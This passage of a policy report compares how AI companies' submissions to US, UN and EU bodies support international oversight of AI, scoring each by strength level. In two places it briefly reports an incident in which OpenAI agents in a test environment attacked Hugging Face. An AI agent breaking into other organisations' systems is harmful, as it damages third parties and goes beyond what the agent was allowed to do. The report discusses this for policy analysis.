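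- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company
- how to keep people in charge, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

An OpenAI official told Axios that the incident standards should cover failures in testing as well as in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). OpenAI's proposal for international incident reporting therefore now reflected what the company had learned from an incident that harmed Hugging Face.

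The proposal is level 2, and its wording leaves little room for a higher reading. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" and that each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. In June the company had asked Congress for a mandatory review before release. It evidently thinks such a review is suitable for one government to impose, but not for several to impose together.

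Constantin's list also omits two things raised earlier in the month, a rule for slowing or stopping development and a way to verify compliance. Several AI leaders had just called for a coordinated slowdown, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) noted, and Lehane had wanted shared rules about when development should slow or stop. None of the list's three subjects is such a rule, though a trigger for human review could become part of one. Altman had told the Security Council that common standards should let countries "verify compliance", which could be as high as level 3. The written proposal is slightly weaker than his speech, but much closer to it than OpenAI's 2023 filing was to the essay its founders had published three weeks before.

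OpenAI had wanted China inside a global body in May, but China is not among the countries whose safety institutes it later wanted to build on. Those countries are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Yet that same weekend Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Curi expects industry recommendations to heavily influence the American approach to those talks. If she is right, officials may treat the limits in OpenAI's proposals as the most that the industry will accept.

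### Anthropic

Amodei differed with OpenAI on the central provision of its blueprint, under which the company would decide whether to release a model that did badly in an evaluation. The regulator he proposed in the same month could block the release of an unsafe model. Both proposals are level 0 despite this difference.

This difference also affects how international agreements could be enforced. If several governments later agreed that no company should release a model above some level of risk, each would need a domestic authority that could enforce the agreement. The regulator Amodei proposes would already have that power, but Congress would have to amend the law OpenAI wants before CAISI could do the same. A strict domestic proposal can therefore be a better foundation for international oversight than a weaker one with more text about cooperation.

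The two companies are closer on competition law. OpenAI asked in the blueprint for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. Amodei's September plan also depends on government help, but he wants companies to be free to agree on limits to the speed of progress. An exemption written for OpenAI's purposes might not cover such agreements.

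OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, its closest equivalent to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. The assessments would cover models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Both the assessments and the embedded evaluators would help a foreign government trust American claims about safety, if it were allowed to see the results. OpenAI proposes that CAISI use the findings from its assessments to coordinate with international partners.

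The comparison is uneven because Amodei wrote his essays under his own name, while OpenAI published its blueprint as a company. Anthropic's positions on particular bills could be stricter or looser than those its chief executive takes in his essays.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six days after Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It lists no one from Microsoft.

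The two-page accord has four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

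As Mascellino describes it, the text doesn't commit any company or the US government to work with another country, so the accord is level 0. The standards could still spread abroad, because most of these companies sell the same models around the world, but foreign governments would not help write them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties even within the United States, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

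The accord Brockman signed was very different from the international agency he had helped propose in May 2023. At Bletchley Park, Musk had said he wanted an independent referee, and he now accepted an auditor who reports to a committee of the company's own board. But neither signature contradicts the earlier request, because a person can accept voluntary audits and still want an inspectorate. The omission of an international commitment also fails the first condition for counting silence as evidence. Such a commitment would have been surprising in the White House's own accord, presented a week after the president had told the UN that he rejected global control of AI.

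The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered both the accord and the launch of Team Human, a public campaign that takes a very different approach by calling for an international agreement to slow AI down.

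The accord is a poor guide to what Google, Meta and xAI want from Congress. Zuckerberg told the White House meeting that companies needed to build public confidence that AI works as intended, which is compatible with nearly any bill. In July Lehane praised the "thoughtful ideas" on international standards in a new paper by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but the paper does not necessarily represent Google's position on legislation. Microsoft's absence from the list of signatories does not show that it refused to sign. A coder should leave all four companies unscored on federal legislation in 2026 rather than record them as silent.

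### Whether domestic rules have to come first

OpenAI's main argument for starting at home is that the United States cannot lead other countries towards standards it has not adopted itself. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues more practically that strong national institutions can learn how to evaluate frontier models, and that a network of them can then share methods and accept one another's evidence. This is persuasive up to a point, because a foreign government has little reason to trust an American test result if the American agency has nobody who can run the test properly. And since most of the leading developers are American, one act of Congress would cover more of them than a treaty among thirty other countries.

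Domestic law can also change what companies want. The United States banned most aerosol uses of ozone-destroying CFCs in 1978, nine years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers limited at home then had a commercial reason to want limits on their foreign rivals. For the same reason, an AI developer under a strict federal law might support international rules more strongly than it does today.

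However, nine years is a very long time in AI, and Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months. The main objection to putting national rules first is that nobody has said when the international part would begin. Under the blueprint, the safety institutes might help check compliance "over time" and would support joint action "if additional safeguards become necessary". OpenAI wants Congress to set a deadline for CAISI's evaluation of each model, but proposes no date for any joint government action. According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), Congress had not passed a federal framework when Lehane wrote in September and was due to adjourn in December.

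A sequence of steps is also less likely to be completed than any one step in it. Suppose Congress has to pass a law, CAISI has to get the money and staff, other countries have to adopt compatible rules, and the network of institutes has to start checking compliance. If each step had a 70% chance once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is invented, and the second step could be more likely than that, because a Congress that passed a strong law would probably fund CAISI well too. Still, a company may sincerely support every step even though it should expect that they won't all happen.

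How necessary the sequence is depends on the strength of the oversight. Sharing information (level 1) does not need a new American law. Bessent and He were discussing incident notifications without one, and OpenAI already has a testing partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for national standards and also supports sharing evaluations among the safety institutes of "democracies and like-minded nations". Voluntary standards (level 2) can develop at the same time as domestic rules. OpenAI is already helping to write some through the Appia Foundation, a new body that turns international standards into criteria outside assessors can use.

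The argument is much stronger at levels 3 and 4. Inspectors need access that only national law can guarantee, and a binding limit needs a national authority to enforce it. But OpenAI's blueprint does the least to prepare for these levels, because CAISI would have no power to stop a release. Waiting for American leadership would also let an administration that rejects global governance of AI delay international oversight indefinitely without opposing any particular agreement.

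Readers cannot tell from the wording of OpenAI's proposals whether the company is putting the steps in a sensible order or delaying the last one. Congress could make this clearer with a bill instructing CAISI to open talks with foreign institutes by a fixed date on how to check compliance, whether or not its own evaluations had begun, and to report publicly on the results. Because this would require almost nothing of developers, a company would have trouble justifying its opposition to the bill.

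## Submissions to the United Nations

China is a member of the UN but not of the groups of allies and democracies through which OpenAI and Google wanted the US government to work. A company that wants rules to cover every leading AI country therefore has good reason to write to the UN, and since 2022 companies have been able to do so through several UN consultations.

Google, Meta and Microsoft each sent a submission in 2023, and none asked for more than common standards (level 2). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have made some of the strongest public requests, are not on the UN's list of contributors to that consultation. In 2026 the business submissions that are easiest to find came from associations, so it is hard to tell what any one company wanted.

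### The Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. To prepare it, the UN asked for principles and commitments on seven subjects, including the regulation of AI. The UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists more than 100 papers, including Google's from March 2023 and Meta's and Microsoft's from April 2023.

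In its submission *Global Digital Compact* (2023), Google agreed with a UN background note that the UN compact could promote AI regulation in line with shared global values. Google wanted regulation in proportion to risk, and it asked governments and international organisations to agree on common standards for new digital rules and keep regulators talking to each other. It also thought the compact could draw attention to companies' own principles, such as those it wrote in 2018. These requests are level 2, and they concern market access as well as safety. Google complained that conflicting national rules had become a barrier to trade, and it asked governments not to single out foreign companies.

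Microsoft (2023) argued that AI needed new laws because "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily". Each country would write its own laws through its democratic process and align them with international norms, including the OECD's work. Microsoft wanted the compact to call on governments, civil society and industry to make sure such laws and standards existed, but it did not ask for a new UN body. Its position is also level 2.

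Meta was the most cautious of the three. Meta (2023) named the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI as organisations "already working on those issues", and wanted countries to build on existing best practices and standards "rather than creating inflexible rules". This position is again level 2. It does not count as opposition to international oversight, because Meta was objecting to inflexible rules, which any single country could also write. Meta did want the compact to help coordinate the UN's many digital programmes, partly to avoid duplication.

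Several business submissions to the UN warn against duplicating existing work. These warnings are often reasonable, and companies are not alone in making them. In its 2026 input to the Global Dialogue, the OECD also asked the new forum to avoid duplicating existing efforts. But the OECD runs several of the programmes that a UN forum might duplicate. Industry representatives already take part in the OECD's intergovernmental meetings on AI, and China is not an OECD member. A company that asks the UN to build on the OECD's work is therefore also expressing a preference about who writes the standards.

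The companies wanted the compact to be firmer on other subjects. Meta asked for it to "explicitly oppose data localization", meaning laws that require companies to keep data inside a country. Microsoft wanted international legal frameworks for moving data across borders. These commitments would restrict governments and make it easier for both companies to operate abroad, whereas firm commitments on AI would have restricted the companies.

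### Two group submissions to the compact

Google, Meta and Microsoft also belonged to the Internet Governance Coalition, an industry group whose members included Amazon, Disney and Verizon. In its letter of 30 April 2023, the coalition asked for "interoperable international frameworks" (level 2) but insisted that the compact "should not be seen as a venue to produce detailed digital regulations". It argued that detailed global rules could discourage innovation and quickly become outdated. None of the three companies had objected so bluntly to this form of international oversight in its own AI section. A month earlier, Google had agreed that the compact could promote AI regulation. The two positions are compatible, since the UN can encourage regulation without drafting it, but attributing the coalition's letter to Google would make the company sound more hostile than it was.

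The second group was much more ambitious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter that Musk signed, consulted 41 people from 25 organisations, including two who worked at DeepMind. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) proposes a UN body like the IPCC to analyse the most important challenges from AI (level 1). A footnote mentions proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA that could, in theory, have enforcement authority over high-risk systems, but the group did not adopt the idea.

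Six months later, Hassabis drew comparisons to the same two bodies when he described the institutions he wanted. This overlap does not make the document a statement of DeepMind's position, because participants could give their views anonymously and the institute's staff wrote the synthesis.

### The Advisory Body and the Pact for the Future

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was a co-chair. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, were also members. No one from Anthropic, Meta or xAI was a member.

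The members published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023 and invited comments until the end of March 2024. The report listed functions that one or more institutions would have to perform, starting with the easiest, but did not choose an institution. The first function, at level 1, was regular scientific assessment, as the IPCC does for climate. The last, at level 4, was holding states and companies to agreed norms, and the report did not rule out binding rules. The consultation gave companies that wanted an inspectorate a clear opportunity to ask for one, but it is unclear whether any of the six companies sent comments.

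The final report, in September 2024, recommended measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for AI standards. The members did not recommend an international agency, but thought governments might need one later, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious. OpenAI's founders had also wanted their agency only "eventually", so the report differs from their 2023 essay partly in timing. Murati's membership does not show that OpenAI had given up on the agency, nor does Manyika's show that Google opposed one, because 39 members had to agree on the text and none was speaking for an employer.

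Microsoft welcomed the Advisory Body in a submission on the Pact for the Future, the broader UN agreement that includes the compact. The submission is undated, but it cites company posts from November 2023 and refers to the first half of 2024 as still to come. Microsoft asked for "a global framework that connects various national rules", so that an AI system certified as safe in one jurisdiction could also qualify as safe in another. Smith had proposed the same thing to European readers in June 2023, with ICAO as the model. The submission leaves out the ICAO comparison but keeps the request, at level 2, and is the closest match between an executive's statement and a company's UN filing.

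Microsoft's request for certification is weaker than the globally coordinated licensing regime it supported in its October 2023 document for the British government, since a certificate can be voluntary. Both documents concerned international governance, so Microsoft's requests differed even between audiences open to the idea.

Microsoft wanted much more from the UN on cyberattacks. It asked for the pact to commit all states not to undermine critical infrastructure networks, and for states to recognise cloud services as critical infrastructure protected under international law. It also wanted governments to jointly and publicly name offenders. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of cloud services, and these rules would bind the governments that attack those services.

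### Designing the scientific panel and the Dialogue

In the compact, governments committed to creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They negotiated the terms in 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) represented business in these talks. It calls itself the voice of 45 million companies in 170 countries and develops its positions with policy experts from member companies. The ICC had warmly welcomed the pact, and its secretary general called stronger international cooperation "imperative" (ICC, 2024).

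In March 2025, ICC circulated for comment a draft reply to an early paper on the two bodies (ICC, 2025). The draft supports the panel but proposes that its mandate state clearly that it "does not conduct new research" and only distils existing knowledge, which is level 1. The limit matters more for AI than for climate, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and a panel that cannot run tests depends on what they publish. The General Assembly did give the panel the job of synthesising existing research, but this is poor evidence that business influenced the decision, because the IPCC works the same way. ICC marked the draft as internal, and the version it filed may have differed.

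ICC's reply to a later draft of the resolution dealt mostly with who would sit on the panel. ICC (2025) wanted an open application process and experts from beyond the sciences. Requests like these have no strength level because they concern how a body chooses its members, not its powers. It is unclear whether any of the six companies sent its own comments during the negotiation.

### The first session of the Dialogue

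The UN invited written input to help shape the Dialogue, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It asked respondents what would make the session a success, which of seven themes were most urgent and what role the Dialogue could play in international cooperation. The UN therefore invited discussion of international oversight far more directly than OSTP had in 2025.

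CCIA (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a Washington trade association, is the most detailed business submission. CCIA wanted the Dialogue to complement existing efforts "rather than duplicating" them. Under its proposal, countries would regulate AI according to risk, using voluntary standards from industry-led committees at ISO and IEC. The Dialogue would be a place to share evidence and coordinate "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes".

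The request for voluntary standards is level 2, mainly for market access. In the last phrase, CCIA explicitly opposes level 4, at least in this forum, and this is the clearest such opposition in any of the business submissions. CCIA did not choose transparency, accountability and human oversight as a priority, but that is weak evidence of its views because the form allowed only four choices. The submission does not name CCIA's members, so the text can be attributed only to CCIA.

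The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) published only a short notice of its comments. USCIB (2026) wrote that the Dialogue should be a "credible and inclusive multistakeholder forum" where participants share experience and best practices. CCIA had used the same five words a few weeks earlier. The two associations may have shared a draft or copied a phrase already in use. Either way, treating the two submissions as independent evidence of what business wanted would probably count some of that evidence twice.

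When the session opened on 6 July, ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) asked governments to invest in infrastructure, data and skills, and to support market-driven standards. It also called on governments to work with business and researchers to "align on safety evaluation and testing methods", which is level 2 on safety. ICC did not name the businesses that joined the statement. AFICTA, an African technology alliance, published another version with the same date, *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which does not include the safety passage. A coder who found only that version would record a request about market access and development but miss the one about safety.

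Business also adapted its message to its audience at the UN. In Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic had written about American dominance, while at the UN, ICC and CCIA wrote about inclusive adoption. Governments' top priority there was helping countries that lack skills and computing power. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs also featured the lack of skills and computing power prominently in their summary of the session.

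The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, asked for considerably more. Meta wrote in 2023 that it had been a member since 2013. GNI's joint submission with a research centre in Delhi asked states and companies to make concrete commitments, and asked the Dialogue to help create "mechanisms to hold actors accountable" (CCG and GNI, 2026). This is level 3 because somebody would have to check compliance, and the upper limit is 4. Like the Internet Governance Coalition's letter, the submission is not Meta's own position, but it shows that organisations companies join sometimes ask for at least as much as their executives do.

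| Submission | Main request | Level | Role for the UN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, compact, 2023 | Common standards for digital rules | 2 | Host a dialogue among regulators; spread best practices |
| Microsoft, compact, 2023 | National AI laws in line with international norms | 2 | Call on others to act |
| Meta, compact, 2023 | Build on existing standards | 2 | Coordinate existing programmes |
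| Microsoft, pact, undated | Safety certificates valid across borders | 2 | Prepare a lasting framework |
| Internet Governance Coalition, compact, 2023 | Interoperable frameworks | 2; opposes detailed global rules | Set general approaches |
| CCIA, Dialogue, 2026 | Voluntary industry-led standards | 2; opposes binding frameworks | Share evidence |
| ICC, Dialogue, 2026 | Aligned safety testing; market-driven standards | 2 | Publicise what works |
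| CCG and GNI, Dialogue, 2026 | Accountability for states and companies | 3, up to 4 | Develop commitments and ways to enforce them |

### Searching for a submission that may not exist

The UN publishes submissions separately for each consultation, so a search has to start on the right consultation's page. Reading the whole list of contributors is better than searching it for company names. For example, the compact's list has an entry for "25 stakeholders in the field of AI", and DeepMind's name appears only in the file itself. The coder should then try the names of parent companies and subsidiaries, and check the websites of companies and associations, which often post their own submissions, as CCIA did.

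A transcript is a safer source for oral remarks than a summary. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) covers a panel at a UN summit where Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum praised the voluntary safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul in 2024. Meserole thought they suited risks that could appear suddenly and at great scale. The short summary at the top of the page credits these points to Meserole, but the longer session report credits them to another speaker, and a reader needs the transcript to settle which is right. But transcripts can also be wrong. The UN's *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the Dialogue's opening, gives the number of written contributions as "over 50 1,600".

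If a search finds nothing, the coder should choose between three descriptions:

- **Not found** means that a search failed. The coder should give its date and the names and websites it covered.
- **Not published** means that there is evidence of a submission, such as a company's announcement, but no public text. USCIB's comments would be in this category if a thorough search turned up only the notice.
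- **Not submitted** requires a complete list of contributors, or confirmation from the company or the UN.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the UN's list for the compact. This is stronger evidence that they did not contribute than a failed search would be, but it is not quite proof, because either company could have contributed at a meeting or through another group. xAI is not on the list because Musk announced the company after the consultation had closed.

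A limited search found no submission to the 2026 Dialogue from any of the six companies, but Microsoft was the only one searched for by name. It is also unclear whether the UN has published the inputs it received, although CCIA (2026) asked it to do so in March. All six companies should therefore be recorded as "not found", and this evidence does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic ignored the Dialogue.

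### Indifference or a weak forum

If the companies did stay away, the simplest explanation is that the UN cannot bind them. The Dialogue produces a co-chairs' summary, and even a treaty would bind companies only through national law. A policy team with limited time would sensibly focus on legislators instead.

The Future of Life Institute's consultation supports this explanation. Most participants worked for non-profits, universities and research centres that specialise in AI governance, yet 52.9% of the 34 responses came from people who had not known about the compact process. The same share did not plan to make their own submission. Some participants said their organisations had nobody free to follow such processes, or could not tell what effect a submission would have or which of the UN's many AI initiatives deserved their time. A company's absence from the compact process is therefore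 weak evidence of indifference.

But a lack of binding power cannot be the whole explanation, because OSTP's 2025 request created no duties either, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all answered it at length. OSTP did have influence over matters the companies cared about, such as chip exports and state laws. Google, Meta and Microsoft also made long submissions on the compact in 2023, when it covered data flows and internet access as well as AI. Companies seem to make submissions when a forum can affect their business, whether or not it can bind them.

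A submission takes little work. The Dialogue's form had ten written questions with a limit of 300 words each, so a complete answer would be at most 3,000 words. In April 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were small enough to have a plausible excuse for missing a UN deadline, although both answered NTIA's request by June. By 2026 they had far larger staffs.

The executives also took an interest in the UN itself. Altman and Amodei both accepted invitations to brief the Security Council in September 2026, 11 weeks after the Geneva session. Clark of Anthropic, Smith of Microsoft and Manyika of Google all sit on the UN-backed AI for Good Global Commission. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission has made connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. Executives may prefer meetings with heads of state to questionnaires. That would be reasonable for anyone who wants influence, but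 it leaves the companies with few written requests to the UN that others can hold them to. A written request for a strong UN body would also have annoyed the White House, which rejects the idea.

The Dialogue's next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could show whether the companies will formally submit what their executives have proposed. If the UN asks for written inputs again, OpenAI could submit the testing standards that Altman described to the Security Council, and Anthropic could submit Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Neither company would have to write much new material.

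## Submissions to European institutions

Unlike the UN and the other bodies covered so far, the European Union can impose large fines on frontier AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine could be around $10.5 billion.

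Four of the six companies signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. xAI signed one of its three chapters. Meta refused to sign, and three months later it asked the European Commission to delete the rules the code is based on.

### Regional law and global oversight

A company can oppose a clause in the AI Act and still support a global body. The clause may be badly drafted, or the company may think that 27 states are the wrong group to set the rule. Accepting the Act doesn't show support for a global body either, since a company may do so only to keep its European customers.

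Comparing functions is more useful. An international agency and the regulators enforcing the AI Act would both need to inspect companies, learn about accidents and punish violations. If a chief executive calls for one of these functions globally and the company opposes it in Brussels, the two positions are in tension.

| Function | What the Act and its code provide | Similar request by an executive |
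| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluation | The Commission can test models; code signatories usually have to use independent evaluators too | Audits and inspections (OpenAI's founders, 2023); an auditing body (Hassabis, 2023); a referee (Musk, 2023) |
| Incident reporting | Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Quick reporting by developers (Altman, 2026) |
| Penalties | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the market | Power to restrict deployment (OpenAI's founders, 2023) |

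A company's reason for objecting to a European rule also matters. An objection to the reach of European copyright law has no bearing on a global safety agency, but an argument that governments should regulate only the uses of AI, and never the models themselves, would rule out such an agency too.

### OpenAI's 2022 white paper

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use and placed heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because their makers do not intend them for a single use. By 2022, European lawmakers were considering whether to treat some of these models as high-risk by default.

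*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests to show that OpenAI lobbied for weaker EU rules on AI. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels and expressed concern about the proposed AI Act's high-risk category. A Commission source recalled that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

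OpenAI gave a fuller answer that September in a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it conceded that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It made several specific requests:

- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI thought that rules on labelling AI content would be enough.
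- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.

OpenAI also described its own safeguards at length, called its approach "industry-leading" and worried that its models might count as high-risk despite them.

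The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. The result does not show that OpenAI caused it, since Microsoft and Google, which were much larger and better known in Brussels, had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, Meta lobbied in the same period for open-source exemptions and against strict obligations for general-purpose models. The institute records no position on the Act from Anthropic or xAI.

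Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation when the white paper became public. TIME contrasted OpenAI's public words with its private lobbying. The contrast is real but weaker than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. The subjects also differed, since Altman wanted licences for models above a high threshold of capability, and GPT-3 would have fallen far below it. He was also open about his dislike of the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a warning he soon withdrew.

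In the white paper, OpenAI offered its own safeguards as a reason for lighter legal duties. That argument is harder to reconcile with Altman's statement to senators that independent experts should audit companies like his. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate" and found it confusing that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when lawmakers wanted to make such measures a legal minimum. The request about quick updates is easier to defend, since a long review could leave a known flaw in place for months.

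OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a great deal since. It also told TIME that it had supported the late addition of a separate category for "foundation models", whose providers would have to assess risks and disclose their use of copyrighted data. OpenAI therefore opposed one part of the draft but accepted another, which grew into the final Act's Chapter V on general-purpose models, a chapter Meta later wanted to remove.

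### The Code of Practice

Chapter V of the EU AI Act sets duties in general terms. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain how to meet these duties.

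Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with Chapter V of the AI Act and show the Commission how it does so by other means. Signing commits a company to particular methods of meeting these binding duties, so it is better evidence of the company's position than a letter to the White House.

Independent experts drafted the code for the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces Chapter V. The head of the office said in February 2025 that more than a thousand organisations had taken part (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). The companies commented on successive drafts, and model providers had separate workshops with the experts in charge. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that American technology companies met officials in Brussels on 2 July, when the code was already two months late and observers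 expected a weaker text. The Commission published the code on 10 July.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all three chapters. Their reasons differed:

- Anthropic praised the code in July 2025 for advancing transparency, safety and accountability, which it said it had long supported.
- OpenAI said it would sign and urged Europe to pair the code with more investment and simpler rules. In OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), the company recalls being the first American developer to sign and says the code helps turn legal obligations into "workable, safety-enhancing practices".
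- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign once it had read the documents, and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.
- Google signed with open reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, feared that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe, and named copyright, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets as concerns.

Walker's last concern matches Google's March 2025 advice that the US government oppose disclosures of trade secrets. Google still signed in Europe despite this concern.

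xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. This was the opposite of what a company would do if it merely wanted the lightest duties, because the safety chapter is the most demanding. Signatories have to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Musk's 2023 request for an independent referee and xAI's partial signature fit together fairly well.

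Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that Europe was on the wrong path with AI in general, so Meta might not have signed a narrower code either.

A similar division had appeared months earlier in a voluntary scheme. The G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a website where developers could report how they followed it by answering a standard set of questions. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to upload reports by 15 April. Hersey does not list Meta or xAI among them. The scheme is level 2 because companies report against common standards but nobody checks their answers.

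Voluntary reporting lets companies choose whether to share information with governments. Lisa Soder of the research group Interface pointed out this weakness at the Paris AI summit. She found many phrases like "we may decide" to share information with governments in the frontier safety commitments that companies had just published. The AI Act lets the Commission demand the information.

### What companies wanted from the Digital Omnibus

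In September 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify EU digital law through a planned "omnibus", a single law that amends several others. The subjects ranged from cookies to the "optimal application" of the AI Act, and comments closed on 14 October, according to IAPP's *AI Act, ePrivacy Directive included in European Commission's consultation on digital simplification*. Requests for fewer rules were to be expected because the Commission, like the White House that February, had announced its purpose in advance.

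#### Meta

Meta (2025) made the most extensive requests, asking the Commission to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act, revise the high-risk rules and delete Chapter V. It argued that "band-aid" reforms would not be enough because the problems lay in the design of the rules.

Meta also argued on technical grounds that computing power, which Chapter V uses as a sign of risk, is a poor measure of it. A huge model that only translates could be harmless, while a small one trained for influence operations could do real damage. Newer designs such as DeepSeek's R1 reach high performance with much less computing power. Developers also find it hard to count the operations used in training, and the AI Office's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error.

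The 30% margin of error matters less than Meta suggests. A developer that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 operations could be on either side of the threshold, but one that estimates 10^26 is ten times over it. The point about efficient models is stronger, but it supports a better threshold more than it supports having no rules. The Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are high enough, and lets a provider argue that a model above it is not a systemic risk.

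Meta also objected on principle, writing that the most immediate risks "do not stem from the technology itself, but from how it is used". It argued that regulators should therefore deal with finished systems and rely on existing data, consumer and competition laws. It added that the fears about systemic risk behind Chapter V "have not materialised".

That last claim was contradicted nine months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents were in a test environment, and no customer had used them. Laws against hacking applied to the attack, but regulators would have had no reason to examine the agents beforehand under a rule that covers only finished products.

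Meta's filing explicitly opposes part of a regional regime and does not mention a global agency. However, its argument against regulating the technology itself would apply to an international inspectorate, or to any agreement to pace development, as much as to the Commission. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, later signed "Pacing the Frontier", but only as an individual.

On incident reporting, though, Meta asked for standards organisations and regulators to "jointly define incident severity levels and response deadlines", partly to help countries work together. This request is level 2, and it came almost a year before OpenAI proposed common severity levels to the US government.

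Five months later Meta repeated its general case in a separate review of EU digital law, the Digital Fitness Check. Meta (2026) asked for a halt to new digital legislation and a binding duty on regulators to promote innovation and growth. It gave examples of delayed products, including its AI assistant, which arrived in Europe after a wait of nearly 18 months and without the visual features available elsewhere. Such delays disadvantage Europeans, but several of the examples concern privacy, advertising or competition law, so they provide little evidence about whether rules for frontier models are too strict.

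#### A filing that is probably Google's

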